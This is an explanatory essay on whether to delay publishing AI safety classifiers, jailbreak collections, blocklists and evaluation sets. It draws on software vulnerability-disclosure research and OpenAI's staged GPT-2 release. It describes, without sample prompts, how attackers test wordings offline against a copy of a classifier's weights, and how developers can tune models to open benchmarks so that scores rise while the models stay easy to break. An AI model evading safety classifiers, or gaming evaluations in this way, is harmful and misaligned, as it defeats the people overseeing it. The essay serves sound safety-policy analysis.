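# Delayed publication of AI safety classifiers, jailbreak collections and evaluation sets

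## What would be held back, and what is an expiring embargo?

A *safety artifact* is something that companies or researchers make to test or protect AI systems, such as a classifier that catches dangerous requests, a collection of jailbreaks that have worked, a blocklist, or an evaluation set of questions for models. Publishing one lets outsiders check it, reuse it and find its faults, but also gives it to people who want to defeat it. One answer is an *expiring embargo*, in which the holder commits to withhold the artifact until a stated date or event and then publish it. Whether this is worth doing depends on how fast people exploit or train on published material, and on how much outsiders find when they can look at it.

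### A few basic terms

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a text *prompt*. Developers make a model by *training* it, which means having a computer work through an enormous body of writing and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that writing well. Those numbers are the *weights*, or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The maker of an *open-weight* model lets anyone download the weights, and cannot update those copies afterwards. Makers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and answer customers' prompts over the internet.

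Developers also train their models to turn down some requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. A reply that turns down a request is a *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Known jailbreaks can still work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven known attacks on eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% to about 19%.

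### What publication does to each kind of artifact

A *jailbreak collection* is a record of prompts that got a chatbot to do something it was meant to refuse. It might be a spreadsheet of 300 such prompts, with the date and the chatbot's reply beside each. Hired testers, academics and hobbyists all make them. Developers use them to train the next model to refuse, or to check whether old attacks still succeed. If a collection is published, readers can copy attacks they could never have invented, and skilled readers can work out what the successful prompts have in common and write new ones. The danger lasts as long as the systems in use stay vulnerable, which may be forever for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

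A *safety classifier* is a model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs of an AI system. For example, a company with a chatbot that tutors chemistry students might use a second, small model to score each message from 0 to 1 for how likely the sender is to want help with a poisoning. The company then blocks every message that scores above 0.8 before it reaches the chatbot. AI companies build classifiers like this for their own products and for other firms that run chatbots.

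Publishing the classifier's weights doesn't reveal any attacks, but it lets attackers test wordings in private. While the classifier runs only on the company's servers, an attacker has to try each wording on the live service. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a provider of this kind of access can track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit the rate of requests. An attacker with a private copy can try a hundred thousand wordings overnight, unobserved, and then send the real chatbot only the one that scored 0.3. A *blocklist*, which is a list of addresses, file fingerprints or phrases that a system refuses, has the same weakness, except that attackers don't need to test anything because they can read the list to see what is missing.

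An *evaluation set* is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks for scoring models. A hospital group might write 200 questions about drug doses, put them to five chatbots and buy the one that gives the fewest dangerous answers. Universities, companies and government institutes write such sets, and buyers and regulators rely on the scores. Publishing an evaluation set does damage even without an attacker. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, including the published questions and answers, so the next model has already seen them when it is tested. This is called *contamination*, and it misleads everyone who relies on the score, including the developer. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, keeps 112 of its 142 questions private for this reason. The release plan of *EA-Graph* (2026), a testbed for programs that write software, assumes, without measurements,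 that web crawlers would take in its answers "within weeks of posting".

The kinds overlap, because publishing a set of jailbreak prompts that doubles as a test can both teach attackers and make the test lose its value. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train against open prompts and tune their models to score well with an open judge (the program that marks the answers), so that scores go up while the models stay as easy to break as before.

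### Four choices, and how they combine

The maker of a safety artifact can publish it at once, publish it after a delay, give access only to approved people, or never publish it. Solaiman describes six levels of access for whole AI systems, from fully closed to fully open, but several of them concern ways of running a model on somebody's server, so these four options are enough for safety artifacts.

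Immediate publication brings the most scrutiny but can't be undone. At the other extreme, *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, keeps 500 cases permanently private. Its maintainers run each model on them in-house and publish the score.

*Gated access* means release to approved people under conditions. *EA-Graph* releases its answers only to people who justify their request, and each approved copy contains a unique string of characters, called a canary string. If that string later appears on the web or in training data, the maintainers know whose copy leaked. Solaiman still regards gates on downloadable material as unreliable. Researchers share material within their own circles, and whoever released it cannot see a shared screen, a borrowed password or a forwarded file. On this account, a gate is an obstacle but should not be relied on alone.

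A delay can be combined with restricted access, so that a few people get the material now and everybody gets it later. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper in favour of publishing test questions and models' individual answers by default, allows for a fixed embargo, held-out questions and verified access as ways of limiting contamination. But a leak can end the delay early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service, with the weights to follow. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

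The maker can also choose differently for each part of an artifact, such as its method, results and examples, or a classifier's weights and threshold. *NitiBench+* has 500 secret cases, 498 public ones with verdicts and marking instructions, and another 672 in reserve. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, has a public method, public results and ten to twenty sample grammar items per language that were never part of the live test. However, outsiders cannot rerun the live items to replicate a score.

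They also have to trust that the public sample resembles what stays hidden. *AusClinBench* reports that models answered 68.3% of the public questions and 72.0% of the hidden ones correctly, so the public questions were at least no easier for them.

When the questions in an evaluation set are themselves dangerous, developers can publish the method and withhold the hazardous detail. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models give away hazardous biomedical detail, makes its scoring rubric, code, redacted prompt templates and pooled results public but restricts the operational detail. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, publishes its method and withholds its attack prompts. The company with the chemistry tutor could do something similar by describing its method and error rates on the first day, releasing the weights after a year and never disclosing the threshold.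 An attacker who had the weights but not the threshold could still lower a message's score, but would not know how low it had to be to get past the classifier.

### The parts of a schedule

An embargo of fixed length needs a start date. It could start on the day the maker finishes the artifact, the day the affected developer hears of it, the day a repair goes out or the day the vulnerable model retires, and these dates may be many months apart. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines *coordinated disclosure* in software security as telling the vendor about a flaw first, and the public only after the vendor has had enough time to fix it.

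The next decisions are how long the embargo lasts and what may change that length. A leak is a good reason to end it early, because once attackers have the material, secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders. An unfinished repair is a reason to extend it, but if the holder can extend it without limit, it is no longer an expiring embargo.

Somebody also has to keep the material and carry out the release. A developer whose product looks bad in a jailbreak collection has little reason to want it published, so an outside holder may be safer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes a related proposal for new models, in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering finding. Finally, the schedule has to specify whether the whole artifact or a trimmed version will be released at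 the end.

A complete schedule for the university team's 300 prompts might look like this, with invented numbers. The embargo starts when the chatbot's developer receives the spreadsheet and lasts 120 days, but ends early if somebody else posts the same attacks. The developer may ask once for 60 more days if it can show that it is working on a repair. A second university holds a copy and publishes on the due date even if the team has lost interest. The release includes the prompts but not the chatbot's harmful replies. Choosing real numbers would require evidence about how quickly attackers and defenders move.

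### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known trial of delayed publication in AI concerned a model, not a safety artifact. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing among the likely uses. OpenAI knew that others could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

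The model then came out in four sizes:

| 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What OpenAI promised next |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A public discussion of the strategy in six months |
| May | 355 million | A fuller analysis at the six-month mark; larger versions to partners only |
| August | 774 million | The full model "in a few months", unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
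| November | 1.5 billion | Nothing further: this was the full model |

(Early accounts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. OpenAI had miscounted.)

By the definition above, this was not an expiring embargo at the start, because in February OpenAI set a date for a discussion but not for releasing the model. It gave a conditional release plan only in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the intervals between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

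OpenAI used the time to share the larger versions with four universities and research centres, and to draw up a legal agreement for such sharing. In August it reported a study by researchers at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. By November the Cornell group had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Meanwhile, the Middlebury Institute had shown that, with a little further training, GPT-2 could generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

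Along with the full model, OpenAI released a classifier that detected about 95% of that model's text. The classifier was the only real safety artifact in the episode, and OpenAI published it without delay to help research, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

By November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse, though it had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding is weak support for the delay because it covers the smaller versions, which were already public, and is equally consistent with the delay preventing harm and with the model being too weak to cause much.

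By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a version at full size. Two other teams had adopted staged releases of their own. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, replicated the model and announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. Secrecy had not prevented replication, so keeping the full model from the public depended partly on other people's restraint. That restraint did not last. Other developers released larger models before November, and OpenAI said it had kept to its stages to give the field a complete test case.

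Many researchers disliked how OpenAI handled the release. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had responded largely negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The objection that matters most for embargoes in general came from Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, who argued, as VentureBeat reported, that withholding hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from replicating the work. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists had received the full model before the research came out. CSET found that policy circles responded much more favorably, mainly because somebody had begun to work on norms. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy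 director, defended the decision on similar grounds, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release GPT-2's full weights. It did not repeat the experiment with its next model, GPT-3, which was far more capable. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through a hosted service, partly because it could charge for access.

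## When does waiting before publication reduce harm?

Waiting before publication reduces harm only if the material becomes less dangerous in the meantime, and by enough to outweigh the lost chance for outsiders to find faults. The danger may fall because defenders repair the weaknesses that the material reveals, or because attackers discover those weaknesses on their own, in which case the harm happens anyway and publication adds little to it. Computer security researchers were debating both possibilities for software flaws long before GPT-2, and they disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about how fast attackers and defenders move.

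### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson sketched a proof that, under ideal conditions, hiding a program's source code makes no difference to its security.

Testers find the obvious faults in a program first, and each later fault takes longer. In a large program with many faults, the chance that the next test finds one is about K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every fault λ times harder to find, for friendly testers as well as attackers. Each attempt by an attacker is then λ times less likely to find any given fault, but the testers have done only t/λ worth of effective testing and have left more faults behind. The attacker's chance of finding a fault is therefore (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t, the same as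 if the code had been open.

The equivalence of open and closed systems depends on strong assumptions, which Anderson listed in the 2005 paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The faults must be numerous and independent, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. Anderson wanted to draw attention to the cases where an assumption fails.

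Publishing one attack can lead others to find more. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry examined the processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The same could happen with jailbreaks if many of them exploit one weakness. The first publication would then do far more damage than the jailbreaks in it would do on their own.

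It is also optimistic to assume that vendors will fix faults quickly. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

Attackers have the advantage when a system has a very large number of rare faults, even if faults are fixed quickly. Anderson imagines a program with a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours on the program has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found that particular fault. A safety classifier that misses a very large number of odd wordings resembles this program. Publishing it might bring its owner hundreds of helpful reports and still leave it nearly as easy to get past.

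### Who learns more from disclosure

Peter Swire, a legal scholar, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, and wartime posters said that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled them by asking separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

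| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

An army does not publish a map of its minefields, because the enemy would learn a great deal from it and the army almost nothing. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect this to help defenders a great deal and attackers very little. The decision is harder when publication would help both sides, as is probably true of many jailbreak collections. Gated access is meant to help defenders without helping attackers.

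Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work less well for computers than for armies. A hidden trap works best against the first attack, but hackers can attack a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with little effort and learn something each time. They can do the same to a public chatbot, within whatever limits its provider sets.

How quickly secrecy stops protecting a system depends on how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, objected in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard. AI makes it harder still. In most large automated attacks today, every attempt on a given target is the same, so they all fail or all succeed. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at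 Large Scales*, models AI attackers that vary their attempts and learn from failure. Lohn also finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset much larger increases in the scale of attack. A developer whose classifier is one of several barriers therefore loses less by publishing it.

Swire argues that disclosure is most useful when a defence has many users, nobody can inform the friendly ones without others finding out, and nobody has the authority to make them all install a fix. Jailbreaks that work on thirty companies' chatbots nearly meet these conditions, but a classifier that one company runs on its own servers does not, because the company can tell its own engineers. David Byrden (2004) complained in a mailing-list message, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, that Swire treated disclosure as if it had to cover every detail, which its supporters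 do not ask for.

### Will somebody else find the same flaw?

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, questioned whether researchers should announce flaws at all in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005). A researcher might be the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a warning and a repair (a *patch*) together. Many users install the patch late, and attackers who have read the warning break into their machines. C_pub is the harm from those attacks.

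If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again, and the cost is zero. But with probability p a criminal finds it and exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv. The flaw then becomes public anyway and C_pub follows. Announcing it reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would do a fifth as much harm as the public ones, for example, announcing reduces harm only if p is above 83%.

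Rescorla estimated p, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, from a public database that had 1,391 flaws with usable dates after cleaning. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should find fewer as a program ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. If the supply is practically endless, two people will seldom find the same flaw, and p is close to zero.

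The reading of the data most favourable to disclosure was that somebody finds any given flaw after 48.6 months on average, or about a 22% chance in any one year. It assumes that somebody eventually finds every flaw, so silence only postpones the harm. But people prefer harm later to the same harm now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, immediate disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by criminals would cause at least 12% more harm than discovery by researchers, which Rescorla thought unlikely.

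Christopher Cramer (2004), in *Re: Paper announcement*, objected on a security mailing list that Rescorla's estimate of p was too low. Another critic said that in his experience, the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004), in a mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question and had been studied too little. A later game-theory paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws, which is consistent with Rescorla's formula.

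The number is of little use for AI because it describes people looking for bugs in software from around 2000. Thousands of hobbyists try to jailbreak the same few chatbots, so p may be high for simple tricks and low for elaborate ones. However, Rescorla noted that finding flaws may be worthwhile if a vendor can repair them without revealing them. This was difficult for software that customers ran themselves, because attackers were rumoured to take patches apart to see what they fixed. The exception matters much more for hosted chatbots, whose owners can adjust a classifier without distributing a patch. A researcher can then report a jailbreak, wait for the repair, and publish once the prompt no longer works.

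### Will the developer use the time?

This plan depends on the developer making the repair. Rescorla took repair for granted, but in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), the vendor decides when to release a patch, and a public body gives it a protected period before disclosing the flaw. The vendor bears the full cost of patching quickly but only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best overall. The public body can shorten the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner. Anderson, summarising an earlier version of this work, gave the remedy as either faster disclosure or more liability for vendors.

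On this view, the end date pushes vendors to act even before it arrives. Anderson had seen vendors of security products keep quiet about bugs until television publicity forced them to act, and thought without the threat of eventual disclosure "little may get done". But Anderson also described giving one vendor nine months' notice, which the vendor spent entirely on arguing internally about which department was to blame. Rescorla was more doubtful, and said there was no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software.

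Theory cannot settle this disagreement about how vendors behave; the record of software patching is better evidence. The disagreement matters for the choice between an expiring embargo and open-ended secrecy. If deadlines do not make vendors act faster, an end date still gives outsiders access eventually, but it does not make the material any safer to release by then.

### Do these arguments carry over to AI?

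Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers have borrowed too freely from computer security. One of their examples is Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2 and criticised OpenAI for delaying its release by several months when software researchers often wait only about one. A month may suit software because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. These conditions may not hold elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

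Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

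Waiting to publish a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot can reduce harm because it gives the company time to change the system for all its users at once. Waiting helps less with an open-weight model. Its developer can release a fixed version, but people who want harmful answers have no reason to replace the copies they have.

Shevlane and Dafoe asked which attackers gain from a publication. The most expert can discover the material themselves, and the least able cannot use it even when they have it. Those in between, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", gain most. The zone is wider for material that takes little skill to use. Almost anyone can paste in a jailbreak prompt, but running attacks against a classifier's weights takes some programming. A written description of a method mostly helps people who could nearly have worked it out themselves.

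Grover, a model from the University of Washington, could both write fake news and detect it. When the researchers used the detector to filter Grover's own articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers then trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe gave this as a reason against making such detectors freely available.

They rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They recommended that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Publishing does less harm, however, if attackers would discover the same thing themselves.

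### A simple model of the best date

These theories suggest what to measure, but they don't give a publication date for any particular artifact. The model below gives one as an illustration only. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the papers above.

Let h be the extra harm from publishing today, beyond what attackers would do anyway. Repairs and independent rediscovery wear this extra harm away at a rate a per month, so that after T months a fraction e^(−aT) of it is left. Let s be the value of a month of outside scrutiny, which everyone loses for as long as the material stays secret. Publishing after T months then costs

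L(T) = h·e^(−aT) + sT.

At the start, waiting one more month removes about ah of harm and costs s. If ah is no bigger than s, the holder should publish today. If ah is bigger, waiting is worthwhile until the harm removed each month has fallen to s. Setting a·h·e^(−aT) equal to s gives the best date:

T* = ln(ah/s) / a.

Never publishing costs sN, where N is the number of months for which the material would have been useful. With s = 5 and N = 24, that is 120. Three cases show how the choice changes:

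| Material | h | a | Cost of publishing today | Cost at the best later date | Cost of never publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of a hosted chatbot under active repair | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | **33**, after 4.6 months | 120 |
| Jailbreaks of a powerful open-weight model | 200 | 0.04 | 200 | 184, after 11.8 months | **120** |
| A classifier for insults on a games forum | 60 | 0.04 | **60** | None: every delay costs more | 120 |

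In the first case, half the danger is gone after six weeks, and an embargo is by far the best choice. In the second, that takes about 17 months. Publishing on the best date is then only slightly better than publishing today, and never publishing is better than either. The insult classifier's danger fades just as slowly, but it was small to begin with, so the holder gains nothing by waiting.

At the slower rate, no value of h makes an embargo the best choice. When waiting is worthwhile at all, the total loss at the best date is (s/a) × (1 + ln(ah/s)), which is always more than s/a. It can be less than sN, the loss from permanent secrecy, only if 1/a is less than N, meaning that the average life of the danger is shorter than the useful life of the material. At a = 0.04, the danger lasts 25 months on average and the material is useful for 24. For very harmful material, the danger must fade considerably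 faster. With h = 200, an embargo is better than permanent secrecy only if half the danger disappears within about seven months.

An expiring embargo suits material whose danger fades fairly quickly. When the danger fades slowly, the holder should usually publish at once if the danger is small and withhold the material if it is large. If rediscovery were the only reason the danger faded, and were as slow as in Rescorla's most favourable estimate, an embargo would make sense only for material that stays useful for more than four years. The case for embargoes on AI safety artifacts therefore depends mainly on fast repair.

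### What the formula leaves out

Publication cannot be undone, so waiting is more attractive if the holder expects to learn something in the meantime. Suppose that a = 0.04 and that h is either 40 or 160, with equal chances. The average is 100, so under the formula, the holder should publish today, with an expected harm of 100. But suppose three months of testing would show which value of h is right. If it is 40, the holder publishes then, and the total harm is about 50. If it is 160, the holder never publishes, and the harm is 120. Waiting therefore gives an average harm of about 85, which is lower than the 100 expected from publishing today.

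The irreversibility of publication justifies waiting only while the holder is learning something, which requires someone to be running tests and a set date for reviewing the results. Some losses from secrecy are also permanent. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice for a year because nobody outside could inspect its classifier, publishing the classifier afterwards does not help the patients who received that advice.

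The formula also uses average harm, so a guaranteed harm of 100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 100,000 both give h = 100. A holder could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, especially if the second is an epidemic. For material like that, the average depends almost entirely on a guess about a very rare event, so a best date of 4.6 months would be falsely precise. It makes more sense to withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest.

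The model also doesn't specify who bears the harms. A developer choosing when to publish its own classifier will also think about its rivals and its reputation. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats competitive advantage as a second motive for secrecy, largely independent of security. A company can therefore choose permanent secrecy even when h is small.

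Finally, the formula treats the repair rate, a, as fixed, but a promise to publish may itself change it. Suppose that in the second case, with h = 200, the weak point is in a hosted system whose developer is slow to fix it. If a firm deadline raised a from 0.04 to 0.5, the best embargo would be six months, and the total harm would be 40, compared with 120 under permanent secrecy. The vendor that wasted nine months would have been unlikely to manage such a twelvefold increase in speed. If the deadline raised a only to 0.1, the total harm with an embargo would be 119, so setting one would hardly be worthwhile.

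## What has delayed disclosure done for software vulnerabilities?

Software companies seem to repair flaws sooner when they expect them to be made public, but publishing every detail immediately also leads to earlier attacks. As a compromise, many security researchers wait a fixed time, often 90 days, before publishing. AI tools now find flaws much faster than people did, and in late 2026 some organisations that use this delay decided to shorten it.

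### From private report to public advisory

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its owner never intended, such as read other people's files. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture makes a photo viewer run instructions hidden in the picture. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher writes privately to the company that makes the viewer and encloses a picture that triggers the fault. The company reproduces the fault, corrects the code and checks that the correction breaks nothing else. It then releases the new version with an *advisory*, a short public notice that names the affected versions and urges people to update. The full technical details, often with a working demonstration, come out at the same time or some weeks later.

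Sometimes a go-between handles the report. The best known is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government funded it in 1988 after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. *Markets for Vulnerabilities?*, by Kannan and Telang, describes how the centre traditionally worked. Unpaid volunteers reported flaws, and the centre verified them. Each flaw stayed private while the vendor was contacted for a patch and "an appropriate time" passed. The centre then sent out a public advisory so that users could protect themselves.

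People disagreed about how long researchers should wait before publishing a flaw. Many researchers suspected that vendors left flaws unfixed as long as they were secret, and in the 1990s some began posting every detail on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq without waiting, a practice called *full disclosure*. Vendors objected that this helped criminals.

Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, took a position between the two. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes had taken more than six months, while some never came. The team therefore gave each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then published the details, whether or not a patch existed.

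This soon caused a quarrel with vendors. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft's software in January 2015, two days before the patch was due, and did the same to Apple within two weeks. The team accepted that publishing so close to a scheduled update was awkward, and from February 2015 it allowed 14 extra days to any vendor that committed to releasing a patch in that time.

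### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

By late July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before vendors had patched them, so vendors had met the deadline, including any grace period, in 95.5% of cases. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since grace periods began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 in the next two weeks, which suggests that many vendors were working to the deadline. The team reports that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

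These are Project Zero's own figures, and they include no comparison group of similar flaws that the team reported without a deadline. Vendors might have become faster even without deadlines. Some also handled Project Zero's reports before other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the effect of publication more directly. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that kept a public database of flaws, and compared how quickly vendors released patches with and without disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, for example, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

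Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. The CERT/CC result suggests that the publisher's standing matters, which would be a reason to have a respected institution hold an embargoed jailbreak collection. But the study measured what vendors did after a flaw became public, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act before that. The study supports deadlines only if vendors who hurry after publicity also hurry to avoid it, as Project Zero's figures suggest they do.

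### Do attackers use what researchers publish?

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through limited disclosure, which gives vendors time to prepare first. They used alerts from 2006 and 2007 from intrusion-detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at firms that outsourced their security. According to Bhattacharya's class summary of the paper, they matched the alerts to a national vulnerability database to account for differences between the flaws.

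After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. The total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and over a shorter period, when fewer firms would have installed a patch. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately choose busy periods, when defenders are stretched. If so, full disclosure would be especially risky now that AI is producing so many reports.

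Some of the apparent acceleration in the study could be faster detection. An intrusion-detection system often recognises an attack only after somebody has written a signature for it, and full disclosure may help people write signatures sooner. Alerts also record attempted attacks, many of which fail.

A third arrangement, which became common in the early 2000s, combines delay with restricted access. Firms such as iDefense paid researchers for flaws and, as Kannan and Telang explain, passed the information to subscribers, who could protect themselves before the public knew. Despite the risk that subscribers would leak the information, an analysis of two years of security alerts found that this kind of disclosure slowed the spread of attacks, lowered the risk of an attack and reduced the number of attempts. That is a better result than either extreme in the Mitra and Ransbotham comparison,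 but firms that didn't subscribe got no early warning.

The same complaint arose in 2026 over Anthropic's restricted programme, which gave partner organisations early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities. The partners had at first asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting them share findings outside the programme, after lawmakers and others argued that the restrictions could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

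Project Zero argues that even publishing an unpatched flaw does little to help attackers in the short term, because a modern attack usually needs a chain of several flaws and the team typically publishes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have managed without it. This argument fits poorly with the finding that full disclosure speeds up attacks, but the firms in that 2006–2007 data faced flaws of every kind, while Project Zero publishes a small number of unpatched flaws, each after a long private warning. The argument also applies poorly to jailbreak prompts, which take almost no skill to use.

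### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. A common measure of how long that lasts is the *time to exploit*, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, averages it over flaws that attackers are known to have used. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before there was a patch.

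The average leaves out the many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so it does not predict what will happen to a typical flaw. It also combines negative numbers for *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, with positive numbers for flaws first exploited after the patch. If attackers first exploited seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three others 14 days after it, the average would be −7 days, although no attack began a week before a patch.

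Of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 came under attack only after a patch, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported. The mean time to exploit that year was still plus five days. According to prog.world's news summary *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant had left out 15 flaws with unusually long intervals, and including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. If that is right, the mean depends heavily on about a tenth of the cases.

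Some of Mandiant's first-attack dates are also estimates, because victims often keep the dates private or give only a month or a quarter (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days*). Better detection may explain some of the trend too, since defenders now notice early attacks they would once have missed. The number of known zero-days has not risen steadily. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

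Even so, attackers move fast once a patch is out. Of the 41 flaws that they first exploited after a patch in 2023, they exploited 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Publishing a working attack had no consistent effect on the timing. prog.world contrasts two flaws, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers began exploiting one, in a payment add-on for online shops, the day after a working attack became public. They took almost three months to exploit the other, in Fortinet's network equipment, because it was hard to profit from.

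Both sides of the disclosure argument can cite the −7 figure. It means that secrecy often fails to keep a flaw from criminals until the patch is out. But it also means that patches were not ready when the attacks began, so publishing the details then would have invited more attackers. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch came out, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security.

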